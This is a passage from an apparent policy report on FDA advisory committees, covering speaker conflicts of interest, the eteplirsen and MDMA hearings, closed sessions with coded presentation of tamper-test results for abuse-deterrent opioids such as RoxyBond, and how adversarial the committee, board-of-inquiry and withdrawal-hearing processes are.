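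Matthew McCoy and colleagues then studied FDA's committee on anesthetics and pain drugs, including opioids. At the 15 meetings they covered, from 2009 to 2017, 91 people made 112 speaking appearances. Speakers disclosed a tie in 22 appearances, and the researchers' online searches found an undisclosed tie that predated the meeting in six more, for a total of 25% of appearances. In another 15, the researchers found a tie but couldn't tell when it began. According to Penn LDI's *Conflict of Interest Among Public Speakers at FDA Advisory Committees*, 68% of all speakers supported approval, compared with 86% of those with a tie that predated the meeting.

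Penn LDI adds that speakers who disclosed a tie were "six times more likely" to support approval, but the figure is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities. If 90 of 100 speakers with ties supported a drug, and 75 of 100 without ties did, the first group would be 1.2 times as likely to support it. But its odds would be 9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the second group, so the odds ratio would be 3. McCoy's estimate is also imprecise because the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 28.6.

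The pattern is similar for heart and kidney drugs. In *Financial conflicts of interest during meetings of the cardiovascular and renal drugs advisory committee*, Bertolino, Kinder and colleagues (2022) examined 20 meetings between 2009 and 2019. Of 88 speakers, 35 (40%) disclosed a financial tie, most commonly travel costs, and 30 of them spoke positively about the drug. The odds ratio for positive testimony was about 5 for speakers with a financial tie and about 13 for speakers who had the disease. Both estimates are rough, but having the disease may give a speaker a much stronger reason to want a new drug than having travel costs paid.

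The largest of these studies, published by Leah Rand and colleagues in November 2025, covered 161 meetings of FDA's drug committees from 2015 to 2023. Each meeting included a vote on approving a new drug or a new use for an existing one. According to HealthDay (2025), 155 of the meetings had public speakers. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, a release from the lead author's institution, reports 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people. Patients and their families gave 48% of the testimonies and clinicians 21%.

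Overall, 82% of the speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest. Those with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who reported none. Among patients and relatives who had experience with the drug, 99% supported approval. Public health advocates from organizations not tied to a particular disease, such as Public Citizen, were the only group that mostly opposed it. They gave 13% of the testimonies, and 72% of theirs did not support the drug.

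Rand's 11% looks much smaller than the odds ratios in the older studies. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for favorable testimony from speakers with ties. Part of the gap comes from the different measures. When most speakers without ties already support a drug, those with ties can't be many times more likely to do so.

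A financial tie also doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand said that 44% of patients and relatives disclosed a conflict, mostly for travel, and that most patients can't afford the trip to FDA's headquarters in suburban Maryland. A sponsor may pay for people who already like the drug to attend. This would produce the same statistics as paying people to change their views, and could distort the hearing just as badly.

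The 99% figure probably also reflects who attends. Before approval, most people who have taken a drug were in the sponsor's trials, and those who felt worse or dropped out have little reason to travel to a hearing. At the device safety meetings that White and colleagues studied, which took place after the devices had gone on sale, 30% of patients asked FDA to recall the product. By then, injured patients had had time to find one another and organize.

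### Whether testimony changes votes

These studies can't establish how much the speakers influence a committee. Most record what people said and what ties they disclosed. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that her team couldn't connect testimony with recommendations because members consider so much other evidence. Bertolino and colleagues cite earlier work that found a link between positive testimony and approval, but an effective drug should get both positive testimony and favorable votes, so the link could exist even if the testimony didn't influence the votes.

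There is also little variation to study. If patients who took the drug support approval 99% of the time, their support is almost the same for good drugs and bad ones. Committee members would learn more from details such as which symptoms improved or what it was like to live with a side effect. Rand's team is now interviewing committee members and former FDA employees about how they use such testimony. The interviews could reveal whether a speaker ever changed someone's mind, although members may not be good judges of what persuaded them.

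### Eteplirsen, April 2016

On April 25, 2016, FDA's committee on nervous system drugs considered eteplirsen, which Sarepta later sold as Exondys 51. It treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys the muscles because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects them. Sarepta's main evidence came from 12 boys. After a short period in which four received a placebo, all 12 took the drug, and the company compared their ability to walk with records of untreated boys elsewhere.

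FDA's reviewers doubted this comparison. How far a boy walks in six minutes depends partly on how hard he tries and how much his parents and doctors encourage him. The drug also seemed to produce very little dystrophin, on average less than 1% of the normal amount.

More than 50 people spoke in the public hearing, nearly all of them in favor of approval. Boys and their parents described abilities that the walking test did not measure, such as opening a bottle or lifting an arm. This helped the committee understand what a small benefit could mean to a family. But the testimony couldn't fill the gap in the evidence, because everyone involved knew the boys were taking the drug and nobody could know how they would have done without it.

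The committee voted 7 to 6 that the rise in dystrophin was not enough to predict a benefit. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the main study had not shown the drug to be effective. One neurologist who voted no told reporters that what he had heard convinced him the drug worked, but that FDA had asked a different question. The testimony seems to have affected his opinion of the drug without changing his vote.

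FDA approved eteplirsen that September over its reviewers' objections. The official basis for approval was the increase in dystrophin, and FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm a benefit. Many critics believed the families' campaign had influenced the agency. The hearing was only one part of that campaign, so its own effect is impossible to isolate.

### MDMA-assisted therapy, June 2024

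Speakers at another hearing raised doubts about the trials themselves. On June 4, 2024, FDA's committee on psychiatric drugs considered an application from Lykos Therapeutics to use MDMA (ecstasy) with talk therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Lykos had run two large trials with good results. But most participants could tell whether they had received MDMA or a placebo, so their expectations could have affected how they rated their symptoms. In its briefing document, FDA also criticized Lykos for not collecting enough information about effects such as euphoria, which matter for judging whether people might abuse the drug.

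Several veterans and former trial participants told the committee that the treatment had changed or saved their lives. Other speakers alleged that people involved in the trials had encouraged participants to report good results and discouraged them from reporting harm. They also described an earlier Canadian trial in which a therapist had sexual contact with a participant. Lykos defended the integrity of its data.

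The allegations were not entirely new. Critics had already petitioned FDA for a longer hearing, and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses the value of medicines, had discussed similar concerns in a public report. But the hearing put the allegations on the committee's record, and some members returned to them in the discussion. Members could ask questions that day but could not investigate the claims, because only FDA could inspect trial sites and examine the original records.

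The committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In August 2024, FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial. The journal *Psychopharmacology* then retracted three papers on earlier MDMA trials because of unethical conduct at one study site. The committee might well have voted no without the allegations, since it had other strong reasons to.

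At both meetings, the speakers knew things the committee could not easily learn from a table of trial results. The eteplirsen families described benefits that the main test had missed, while some of the MDMA speakers questioned how the results had been produced. FDA can follow up on such claims after the meeting, but the committee usually votes the same day.

### The complaint of March 2026

On March 5, 2026, a senior FDA official, speaking on condition of anonymity, attacked the whole process in a call with reporters. BioSpace's *Prasad’s Request To Remain Anonymous Shines Light on FDA’s Transparency Problem* identifies him as Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA center for vaccines and gene therapies and had co-written the 2016 study of cancer drug hearings. He was on the call to defend FDA's demand that the biotechnology company uniQure run another trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's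 disease.

According to Fierce Biotech, the official called advisory committees costly and slow, and said they often rely on "oomph and flash instead of scientific truth". He argued that companies have a strong incentive to choose who speaks and pay for them to come. He also complained that some members don't do the reading, ask questions that show how little they understand, and may have financial conflicts that FDA has waived.

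Research, including his own study, supports his complaint about the speakers. But it supports only part of what he said about conflicts among members. Gentilini and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties affect their votes, and several studies suggested that such ties became less common after Congress tightened the rules in 2007.

Less visible ties to industry remain common. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative on the committee was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor itself. These representatives join the committee's discussion, so an undisclosed tie may matter more than one held by a member of the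 public who speaks for five minutes.

The official based his claim that members were unprepared on his own impression of their questions. Even if he was right, FDA could choose better-prepared people and grant fewer waivers while continuing to hold meetings, since it recruits most of the members, sends them the documents, and decides whether to grant waivers.

Several people defend the hearings in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, STAT, 2026). Jamie Sullivan of the EveryLife Foundation, a rare-disease group, values them because they show patients and other companies how FDA is thinking. Richard Pazdur, a former head of FDA's drug center, argued that public meetings matter more when there is a risk of political influence. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch thought a committee meeting would have been the best way to handle the uniQure dispute.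 The company and FDA could have presented their data in front of each other, and people with Huntington's disease could have responded to both.

An open meeting can also show outsiders disagreement inside the agency, whereas an anonymous briefing gives them only the official's version. The committee on aducanumab, for example, received the FDA statistician's objections. At the eteplirsen meeting, Janet Woodcock, who then headed the drug center, reminded the committee that the law allows flexibility for serious diseases, while her own reviewers were criticizing the evidence.

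Some supporters of public meetings doubt that holding more of them would be enough. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told STAT that there is no point in a meeting if FDA has already made up its mind. According to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Open Public Hearing Changes Urged*, patient groups want more time at the hearing for people who have taken the drug, while consumer groups and academics want FDA to hear from people who were harmed and to learn more about speakers' finances.

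Some proposed fixes are simple. Rand and her colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure, which FDA could check against organizations' tax filings and the federal database of industry payments to doctors. They also want the agency to seek a wider range of speakers. FDA could, for example, invite a random sample of trial participants, including those who dropped out, and pay their travel costs itself, so that the committee would hear from some patients the sponsor had not chosen.

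## Closing part of a meeting to protect secrets or dangerous methods

FDA can close part of an advisory committee meeting when the committee needs information that the agency may not publish. It must first make a formal decision and publish its reasons. The public can't respond to evidence presented in the closed part. FDA has closed parts of meetings about a group of opioid painkillers whose laboratory tests also served as instructions for misusing them. Those meetings are a useful precedent for AI evaluations that contain hazardous details.

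### How FDA decides to close a session

The procedure is in section 14.27 of FDA's rules, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025. It has four steps:

1. The designated federal officer or another FDA employee writes a request that lists the matters for the closed session and the reasons for closing it.
2. The Commissioner decides in writing whether the Government in the Sunshine Act permits closing and whether closing is necessary. FDA's Chief Counsel must agree.
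3. The Commissioner limits the closed session to the shortest possible time.
4. FDA publishes the reasons in the Federal Register notice of the meeting. The notice must also mark each agenda item as open or closed and give the times, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations.

The second step has two tests, so secrecy alone does not justify closing part of a meeting. If members can answer FDA's questions without learning a secret, the agency does not need to close the meeting.

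FDA may ordinarily close a session for the Sunshine Act grounds that matter to it, such as trade secrets and personal information. Drafts of regulations and similar internal papers qualify only if their early release would significantly impede something FDA proposes to do. The rule also lists matters that ordinarily have to stay open:

- general test protocols and procedures for a whole class of drugs or devices;
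- labeling requirements for a class of products already on the market;
- information about a specific product that is already public;
- anything else that the Sunshine Act's grounds don't cover;
- the committee's work on its advice.

FDA may move a public matter into a closed session if it is "so inextricably intertwined" with a secret one that separating them isn't feasible, or if discussing it openly would compromise the secret.

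In the invented example of the heart-failure tablet, an impurity might enter while the factory coats the tablet. The sponsor could explain the coating process in a closed session, but it would still have to report in public how many patients had liver problems. FDA could also close any discussion of how a change at one stage of the process affected the amount of impurity, because it would be hard to discuss the amounts without revealing the process. The committee would then return to open session to discuss whether the tablet was safe enough to approve.

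### Who may stay in the room

Attendance depends on why FDA closed the session. A transcriber and the designated federal officer attend in every case.

| Person | Session on trade secrets or commercial information | Session on internal papers, personal files or investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Yes | Yes |
| Nonvoting consumer representative | Only if also a special government employee | Yes |
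| Nonvoting industry representative | No | Yes |
| FDA employees whom the chair invites | Yes | Yes |
| Consultants | Yes | No |
| The person presenting the secret, with a reasonable number of employees and advisers | Yes | No |
| Everyone else | No | No |

Keeping the industry representative out of the first type of session protects the sponsor, because that person may work for a competitor.

If someone enters a closed session without permission, they have to leave at once, but the session stays closed and its transcript stays confidential. But if the federal officer and the chair agree to admit someone who isn't on the list, the session becomes open to any interested person.

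This stops FDA from favoring one journalist or friendly organization over the rest of the public, but also from inviting a single well-informed critic who promises to keep the secret. To get into a session on trade secrets, an expert from a consumer group would have to join the committee or become a consultant, while the rule lets the sponsor bring advisers it pays.

### What happens to the records

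Only FDA may make a transcript or recording of a closed session. Under rules printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination of advisory committees* (2011), the agency may not discard or erase the recording. FDA staff could therefore consult it years later, for instance if a product caused a type of harm that members had asked about in private.

The recording does not become part of the administrative record, the official file for the proceeding. This matters because a committee may give advice only on matters that the file covers. According to CustomsMobile, the file contains the written information that the committee considered, transcripts of the open sessions, and only minutes of the closed ones. The minutes must describe the discussion and conclusions completely and accurately. Minutes of closed deliberations can't name members unless they ask to be named, and FDA must delete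 any exempt information before releasing the minutes.

The public can usually read the minutes of a closed session once the committee has approved them and the chair has certified them. But the committee or FDA can order members to keep a matter confidential, for example because deliberations are incomplete. According to FindLaw's copy of section 14.75, FDA may then withhold the minutes until the Commissioner has acted on the committee's advice or decides that an earlier release would do no harm. In the meantime, FDA must write a brief summary for the public. A committee that closes a significant part of a meeting must also publish a report on its activities at least once a year.

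Members may take notes and talk about a meeting afterwards, but section 14.22 of the eCFR bars them from revealing who held which view in a closed session, how many voted each way, or any information the law keeps secret. An outsider can therefore learn what the committee discussed in private and what it concluded, but can't easily find out whether anyone asked the sponsor a hard question.

### Test results that double as instructions

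Some people who misuse opioid painkillers tamper with the tablets to make the drug act faster, or so they can snort or inject it. FDA encouraged companies to develop tablets that are harder to tamper with, and several have done so. If the evidence is good enough, a company may state on the label that its product has properties expected to deter a certain type of abuse. These claims are valuable, so companies and FDA need a way to test them.

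FDA divides the evidence on whether a tablet deters abuse into four categories. In the first, laboratory staff try to get past the tablet's protections against tampering. In the second, researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood of people who take a tampered tablet. In the third, they ask experienced drug users how much they like the effect. In the fourth, they study actual rates of abuse once the product is on sale.

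The laboratory tests make full disclosure risky. A sponsor tries a range of tools on the tablet, picks the most effective ones, and then varies how long it uses them and how it treats the tablet first. It continues until the tablet fails, often under conditions more extreme than most drug users would attempt. The more thorough the testing, the more useful the laboratory notes would be to someone who wanted to defeat the tablet. Publishing everything would therefore distribute tested instructions, but withholding everything would leave nobody outside FDA and the company able to judge whether the company deserved its label.

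*Insights and issues from FDA Advisory Committee meetings on abuse-deterrent opioids* (Miller, Dart and colleagues, 2017) describes how the committee discusses test results in public without revealing the test methods. The committee first meets in a closed session, where the sponsor explains how the tablet works and exactly how the laboratory tried to defeat it. The sponsor also gives members a key that assigns a neutral label to each tool and test condition, then uses those labels to present the results in the open session. Everyone can see how the tablet performed against Tool A, but only people who attended the closed session know what Tool A is.

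Such coded presentations became routine for these products. FDA closed the first 90 minutes of a meeting on a Teva tablet on June 7, 2016, according to its *Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee* (2016), and did the same the next day for a Pfizer capsule. In March 2017, it began a meeting with a closed session on the development of Opana ER, an opioid already on the market. FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee* (2018) again set aside the first 90 minutes for a closed session, this time on a Pain Therapeutics product.

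### The RoxyBond meeting

On April 5, 2017, two FDA committees met jointly to consider RoxyBond, a tablet from Inspirion Delivery Sciences that contains the opioid oxycodone. The tablet is immediate-release, meaning it releases its whole dose soon after someone swallows it. FDA had already approved nine slower-acting opioids with tamper-resistant properties, but no immediate-release opioid labeled as having them.

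According to the Federal Register's *Joint Meeting of the Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee* (2017), the meeting was closed for the first 75 minutes, from 8:00 to 9:15 a.m., and then open until 5 p.m. An hour was set aside for public statements from 1:30 p.m. The notice appeared on March 14, the last day to register to speak. People who couldn't travel to the conference center in Maryland probably couldn't watch either, because in 2017 FDA's drug center did not webcast committee meetings held away from the agency's campus.

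FDA's stated reason for closing the session was to discuss trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The notice does not mention that the test methods could help people misuse opioids. FDA could give this reason because the company, Inspirion, kept its methods private. If Inspirion had been willing to publish them, FDA would have had trouble closing the session on that basis, however dangerous the methods were. The agency did not have to decide whether danger alone would justify closing a meeting.

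The order of the sessions was also unusual. The closed session had to come first because the committees needed the key to interpret the coded results. FDA's rules put the closed part of a meeting after the open part "whenever practicable", which lets members learn from the public discussion which secrets they still need to hear.

That order had a drawback in the afternoon. If a speaker at the public hearing had asked whether Inspirion had tried a particular method, members might have known the answer from the morning's closed session, but they could not have given it in the open session. A second, short closed session after the hearing would have let them take up such questions with the company. FDA would have had to plan it in advance, because the notice must list every closed session.

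### What an outside reader could check

In the 52-page public briefing document that FDA (2017) posted for the meeting, Inspirion used codes throughout its account of the laboratory tests. Letters stand for the tools (up to G) and solvents (up to M), and for temperatures, volumes, stirring methods and pretreatments. A typical result reads like an ordinary laboratory report, but the codes hide the details a reader would need to repeat the experiment.

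Codes have an advantage over blacked-out text because they let a reader tell whether two experiments used the same tool. If the company used Tool G in several experiments, the reader can compare the results and notice if a method that worked well in one test is missing from the next.

The public could read much of the document. Inspirion compared RoxyBond with Roxicodone, an older oxycodone tablet without tamper-resistant properties. In one test of preparing the drug for injection, the laboratory recovered 98% of the oxycodone from a tampered Roxicodone tablet but no more than 2% from an intact RoxyBond tablet. Inspirion also ran a study in which experienced drug users snorted both products after laboratory staff had tampered with them. Of the 31 people who entered the treatment phase, 29 finished. On a 100-point scale, their average peak rating of how much they liked the drug was 71 for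 RoxyBond and 83 for Roxicodone. Twenty-five of the 29 liked RoxyBond less.

A statistician could examine that study's size, design and choice of measures without knowing what the codes stood for. The document also discloses that the staff prepared RoxyBond with Tool G and Roxicodone with Tool E, so a reader could ask why the company had used different tools and whether the comparison was fair.

Readers could also question how Inspirion used these ratings to predict a public health benefit. The company cited research in which a 5-point fall in one rating corresponded to a 10% fall in the misuse of slower-acting opioids. RoxyBond scored 17 points lower than Roxicodone on that rating, so Inspirion scaled up the effect to predict a 34% fall in misuse. This assumes that the relationship is linear and that it holds for an immediate-release product. Inspirion acknowledged the second uncertainty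 in the document.

Anyone could have found an apparent mistake in Inspirion's figures. For a rating called "drug high", Inspirion gave averages of 64 for RoxyBond and 81 for Roxicodone, which are 17 points apart, but described the difference as 28 points. It then argued that 28 points was about three times the difference that, according to earlier research, would change people's behavior. Seventeen points would be about twice that difference. The same averages appear in the preceding paragraph for a different rating, so Inspirion may have copied them by accident and the 28 could be correct. Either way, a speaker at the public hearing could have asked about the discrepancy.

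### What the codes hid

Outsiders could not judge whether the company had chosen the right tests, because the list of letters would have looked just as complete if the laboratory had left out an obvious method. Independent laboratories could not try to reproduce the results. The public had to rely on FDA's reviewers and on committee members, and according to Miller and colleagues, most members of such committees have experience with these tests only from earlier meetings. Because of the codes, specialists outside the committee could not look for gaps that its members might have missed.

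Readers also had difficulty judging how worrying a bad result was. In one series of tests, the laboratory released at most 51% of the oxycodone from RoxyBond, using Solvent H. That result is much more worrying if people can easily get and drink Solvent H than if it is a poison that only laboratories stock. Inspirion described the procedure as a series of complex steps, but readers could not check that description.

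FDA could reduce this problem without revealing the methods. Miller and colleagues advise sponsors to explain their results by describing how much time, knowledge and equipment a method requires, and whether someone could swallow the solvent. FDA's own reviewers could rate each coded method on the same points and publish the ratings. Readers would then know, without relying on the company's account, whether a tablet had failed against a quick and easy method or one that needed a chemist.

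The public sometimes got a second account from people who knew the key. At a November 2018 meeting on another oxycodone tablet, the laboratory tests were presented by one of FDA's own chemistry reviewers, who had less reason than the sponsor to make the tablet look strong.

Codes can also reveal information they are meant to hide. Inspirion's document describes some coded items in general terms, for instance by giving the type of tool a letter stands for or by calling a solvent common. These descriptions help readers understand the results, but they also narrow down what the letters could mean, and someone with enough of them might work out part of the key. To prevent this, a person who knows the key has to read the whole public version as an outsider would, looking for combinations of clues as well as individual secrets.

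Inconsistent labels are a smaller problem. One caption in the document uses "Solution A", while the text usually uses "Solvent A". These are probably the same substance, but a reader without the key can't be certain.

### The votes

FDAnews' *In a Joint Meeting, Advisory Committees Recommend Approval of Abuse Deterrent Opioid* reports that the two committees voted 19 to 0, with one abstention, to recommend approval of RoxyBond. They also voted 19 to 1 that the label should say the tablet deters abuse through the nose, and 16 to 4 that it should say the same for injection. FDA approved the tablet with both claims later that month, making it the first immediate-release opioid with such a label.

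Miller and colleagues list seven meetings on such products between September 2015 and April 2017, which had quite different results. This suggests that committees don't simply accept what sponsors tell them in private, despite the near-unanimous votes.

| Product | Vote on approval | Votes on the proposed label |
|---|---|---|
| Avridi | 23 to 1 against | None listed |
| Xtampza ER | 23 to 0 for | No separate vote for each type of abuse |
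| Apadaz | 16 to 4 for | 18 to 2 against |
| Vantrela ER | 14 to 3 for | 14 to 3 for swallowing, 14 to 3 for snorting, 16 to 1 for injection |
| Troxyca ER | 9 to 6 for | 9 to 6 against swallowing, 11 to 4 for snorting, 9 to 6 for injection |
| Arymo ER | 18 to 1 for | 16 to 3 for swallowing, 18 to 1 for snorting and for injection |
| RoxyBond | 19 to 0 for, one abstention | 19 to 1 for snorting, 16 to 4 for injection |

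The members who considered Apadaz were willing to approve the drug but rejected the company's claim that it deterred abuse. Those who considered Troxyca ER accepted claims that it deterred two types of abuse but rejected the claim for a third. Committees turned down other products, including a slower-acting oxycodone tablet. Members voted 22 to 1 against the tablet and 19 to 4 that its maker had not shown it would deter injection, according to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on Approval of Abuse-Deterrent Labeling for Oxycodone Hydrochloride*.

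These votes show that members can still disagree when information is presented in code. It is unclear from the votes how much members learned from the closed sessions, because the committees also had evidence that needed no code. Avridi, for instance, worked more slowly when taken with food, and members feared that patients in pain would take a second dose too soon. They could discuss that risk entirely in public.

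### Tests that differed from product to product

As committee members gained experience with these products, they wanted every company to use the same tools so that they could compare one tablet with another. Some suspected that companies picked tools that would hide a tablet's weaknesses.

Miller and colleagues reply that the variation has the opposite purpose. Each company looks for the methods that work best against its own product, and a tool that defeats a hard tablet may do little to a capsule full of tiny beads. That is a good reason to let companies add their own tests, but it doesn't explain why they can't all run a common set first. The article itself suggests that FDA could prescribe a common set, with extra tests for each product. Miller and colleagues had helped prepare for most of these meetings and had taken part in them, so they know the procedure well but tend to see it from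 the sponsor's point of view.

The codes made comparison even harder for the public, because a reader can't assume that Tool C in one company's document is the same as Tool C in another's. Megan Polanin was a psychologist at the National Center for Health Research, which accepts no money from drug companies. In *NCHR Testimony at FDA Meeting about Abuse-Deterrent Opioid, Roxybond*, she told the committees that RoxyBond seemed harder to abuse than Roxicodone, but she called a direct comparison with other tamper-resistant opioids "impossible given a lack of sufficient information".

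If FDA gave every company the same tests and secret labels, outsiders could compare products without learning the methods. But this would weaken the legal case for keeping the methods secret. A company can claim that a test it designed for its own tablet is confidential commercial information, but no company owns a standard test that FDA prescribes for everyone. Section 14.27 also ordinarily requires committees to discuss general test protocols for a class of drugs in the open.

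### What happened after approval

Even a perfect laboratory test could not show whether tamper-resistant tablets reduce abuse, because people may switch to another drug or find another way to take the same one. Members at the RoxyBond meeting had reservations about deterrence claims without more evidence from actual use, according to Pink Sheet's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*. FDA's Judy Staffa acknowledged that nobody yet knew what effect these products were having once they were on sale.

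Opana ER had just shown that a drug reformulated to make tampering harder could still cause serious harm. In March 2017, FDA asked its advisers about signs that people had begun injecting the new version instead of snorting it. FDA presented data linking injection of the drug to an HIV outbreak in Indiana and to a rare and serious blood disorder. An inactive ingredient that helped make the tablet tamper-resistant probably caused the disorder. The committee voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June FDA asked its manufacturer to withdraw it.

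This experience affected the discussion of RoxyBond three weeks later. RoxyBond does not contain the ingredient suspected in Opana ER, but some members asked whether its inactive ingredients would be safe if someone injected them. Members suggested a warning about this, according to Pink Sheet's *RoxyBond Gets US Advisory Panel OK For Abuse-Deterrent Claim Despite Excipient Concerns*. Polanin also cited Opana ER in her public statement, and asked FDA to require studies of RoxyBond's actual use as soon as it went on sale. She and the members could raise the issue without the secret methods because the evidence about Opana ER was public.

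The evidence on OxyContin was more encouraging but disputed. Its maker introduced a tamper-resistant version in 2010, and a study by Coplan and colleagues found that abuse and overdose deaths fell afterwards. Inspirion cited the study in its briefing document to support products like RoxyBond, but FDA doubted the conclusions because of how the study measured abuse. By mid-2017, the agency had not allowed any of these products to claim on its label that it reduced abuse in practice. Most had sold too little for researchers to measure an effect.

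## How adversarial the review is and how far FDA follows it

At an ordinary advisory committee meeting, FDA's reviewers are usually the only people with both the data and the speaking time to contest the sponsor's case in detail. If they doubt the product, the committee hears two competing analyses, but if they favor it, objections have to come from committee members or from members of the public, who get a few minutes each. FDA's public boards of inquiry and withdrawal hearings give opponents a stronger role, but the agency has rarely used either.

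### Contest at an ordinary meeting

On April 30, 2026, FDA's cancer drug committee considered AstraZeneca's camizestrant for advanced breast cancer. The company's trial enrolled patients whose blood showed a mutation that makes tumors resist standard hormone treatment. Some switched to camizestrant before scans showed any tumor growth, while the others stayed on their existing treatment. The median time before the cancer got worse was 6.8 months longer for the patients who switched.

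Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal* reports that Mirat Shah, an FDA reviewer, argued that the trial could not show whether switching to camizestrant early was better than the usual practice of waiting until the cancer grows. Patients in the comparison group could not get camizestrant even after their cancer had progressed, so the trial did not test late use. Kevin Kalinsky, an oncologist and paid consultant to AstraZeneca, replied that tumors acquire more genetic changes while doctors wait, which makes them harder to treat. The committee voted 6 to 3 that the company had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit.

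A review is adversarial when someone has the duty and the means to contest the sponsor's case and does so before the people who judge it. The camizestrant meeting came close to this. Shah had the data and time to present her criticisms, and members could question both sides. But neither side had a right to cross-examine the other, and Shah's duty was to give FDA's assessment, favorable or not. Nobody at an ordinary meeting has the job of arguing against approval, but an AI review could give someone that job.

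The review is much less adversarial when FDA's reviewers favor the product. In June 2026, the vaccine committee considered Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. According to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*, FDA's reviewers noted a few gaps, such as missing data on frail adults, but were positive overall. The committee voted 9 to 0 in favor of the vaccine for each of two age groups. The vaccine may well have deserved those votes, but if the company and the reviewers had both missed a flaw, a committee member would have had to find it. The same problem arose with aducanumab, where only the FDA statistician's review gave the committee a detailed case against the drug.

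Ordinary meetings are also poorly suited to disputes about facts. On July 29, 2026, the cell and gene therapy committee discussed deramiocel, Capricor's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The company reported that its trial had met its main goal. FDA's reviewers found no statistically significant benefit because they had used a different version of the statistical plan, the one in place when the trial began. Linda Marbán, Capricor's chief executive, called that version an unsigned, incomplete internal draft, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*. The committee heard each side's account and voted the same day, whereas a court could have heard witnesses on who wrote the plan and what they intended it for.

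That vote was 9 to 3 against the company. The question, which FDA had written, covered only deramiocel's effect on heart disease in these patients, although the trial's main goal concerned the use of their arms. BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy* reports that one member who voted no, Cynthia Tifft, was frustrated by the wording.

The next day, the same committee considered RP1, an engineered virus Replimune developed to treat melanoma. According to Replimune (2026), FDA asked about the company's trial, "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" The committee voted yes, 10 to 3. But the question combined two issues, so a "no" could mean that the results couldn't be interpreted or that they were clear but too small to matter. The question also didn't ask whether FDA should approve the drug, although news reports treated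 the vote as support for approval.

### Public boards of inquiry

Part 13 of FDA's rules lets the agency send a scientific dispute to a board of three outside experts. The board works as a scientific inquiry and does not follow courtroom rules, but it gives the product's critics much more power than an ordinary committee does:

1. FDA publishes a notice of the issues. The FDA center responsible for the product and the other parties then submit the relevant documents they hold, including those that hurt their own case.
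2. The center and the other parties each nominate five people. The Commissioner picks one member from each side's nominees and takes the third, who chairs the board, from any source.
3. Each party presents its case without interruption. The others may then comment briefly and ask the board to pursue particular questions. The chair may also let them put questions directly.
4. The board writes a decision with its findings, evidence and reasoning.
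5. The parties may appeal to the Commissioner, who makes the final decision.

The best-known board considered the sweetener aspartame. FDA approved it for dry foods in July 1974, but John Olney, a neuroscientist, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a trial-type hearing in exchange for a board of inquiry. FDA then suspended the approval while it investigated the quality of the manufacturer's animal studies. The board's three-day hearing did not begin until January 30, 1980.

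Olney argued that aspartame could damage children's brains and might cause brain tumors, which had appeared in some rats that ate it. FDA's food bureau sided with the manufacturer. That September, the board rejected the argument about brain damage but found that the studies had not ruled out a risk of tumors. It recommended withdrawing the approval pending further animal research.

In July 1981, the new Commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and allowed aspartame to be sold. He concluded that the rat studies were good enough to show it was safe. He and the board disagreed, among other things, about how often such tumors occur in rats that have never eaten aspartame. The decision came about 25 months after FDA announced the hearing and seven years after the original approval. In 1987, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA had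 followed the required process.

The board accepted part of the critics' case, but Commissioner Hayes rejected all of it. He still had to respond in detail because the board had published its reasons, whereas an ordinary committee mostly leaves a vote and a transcript. The procedure also let outsiders act as full opponents of a product that FDA's own staff supported, which no other FDA procedure described here does.

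FDA used another board in 1983 to consider Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive. The board advised against approval in 1984, and the manufacturer later withdrew its application. FDA has hardly used the procedure since.

### Withdrawal hearings

FDA can give a drug "accelerated approval" based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that it will probably help patients. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in another trial. If that trial fails, FDA can withdraw the approval. Until the end of 2022, the company could demand a public hearing first.

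At these hearings, the FDA center that had approved the drug argued against the company. A presiding officer from elsewhere in the agency ran the proceedings, and an advisory committee listened and gave advice. Under FDA's accelerated approval regulations, up to three representatives of the company and up to three from the center could question any presenter. Members of the public could speak but not ask questions. The Commissioner then decided, and the center could not lobby the Commissioner's office in private.

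Genentech was the first company to use such a hearing. Its drug Avastin had received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008. An early trial had suggested that it delayed the cancer's growth by more than five months. Later trials found shorter delays and no evidence that patients lived longer. In July 2010, FDA's cancer drug committee voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from the drug's label, and in December the drug center proposed to do so.

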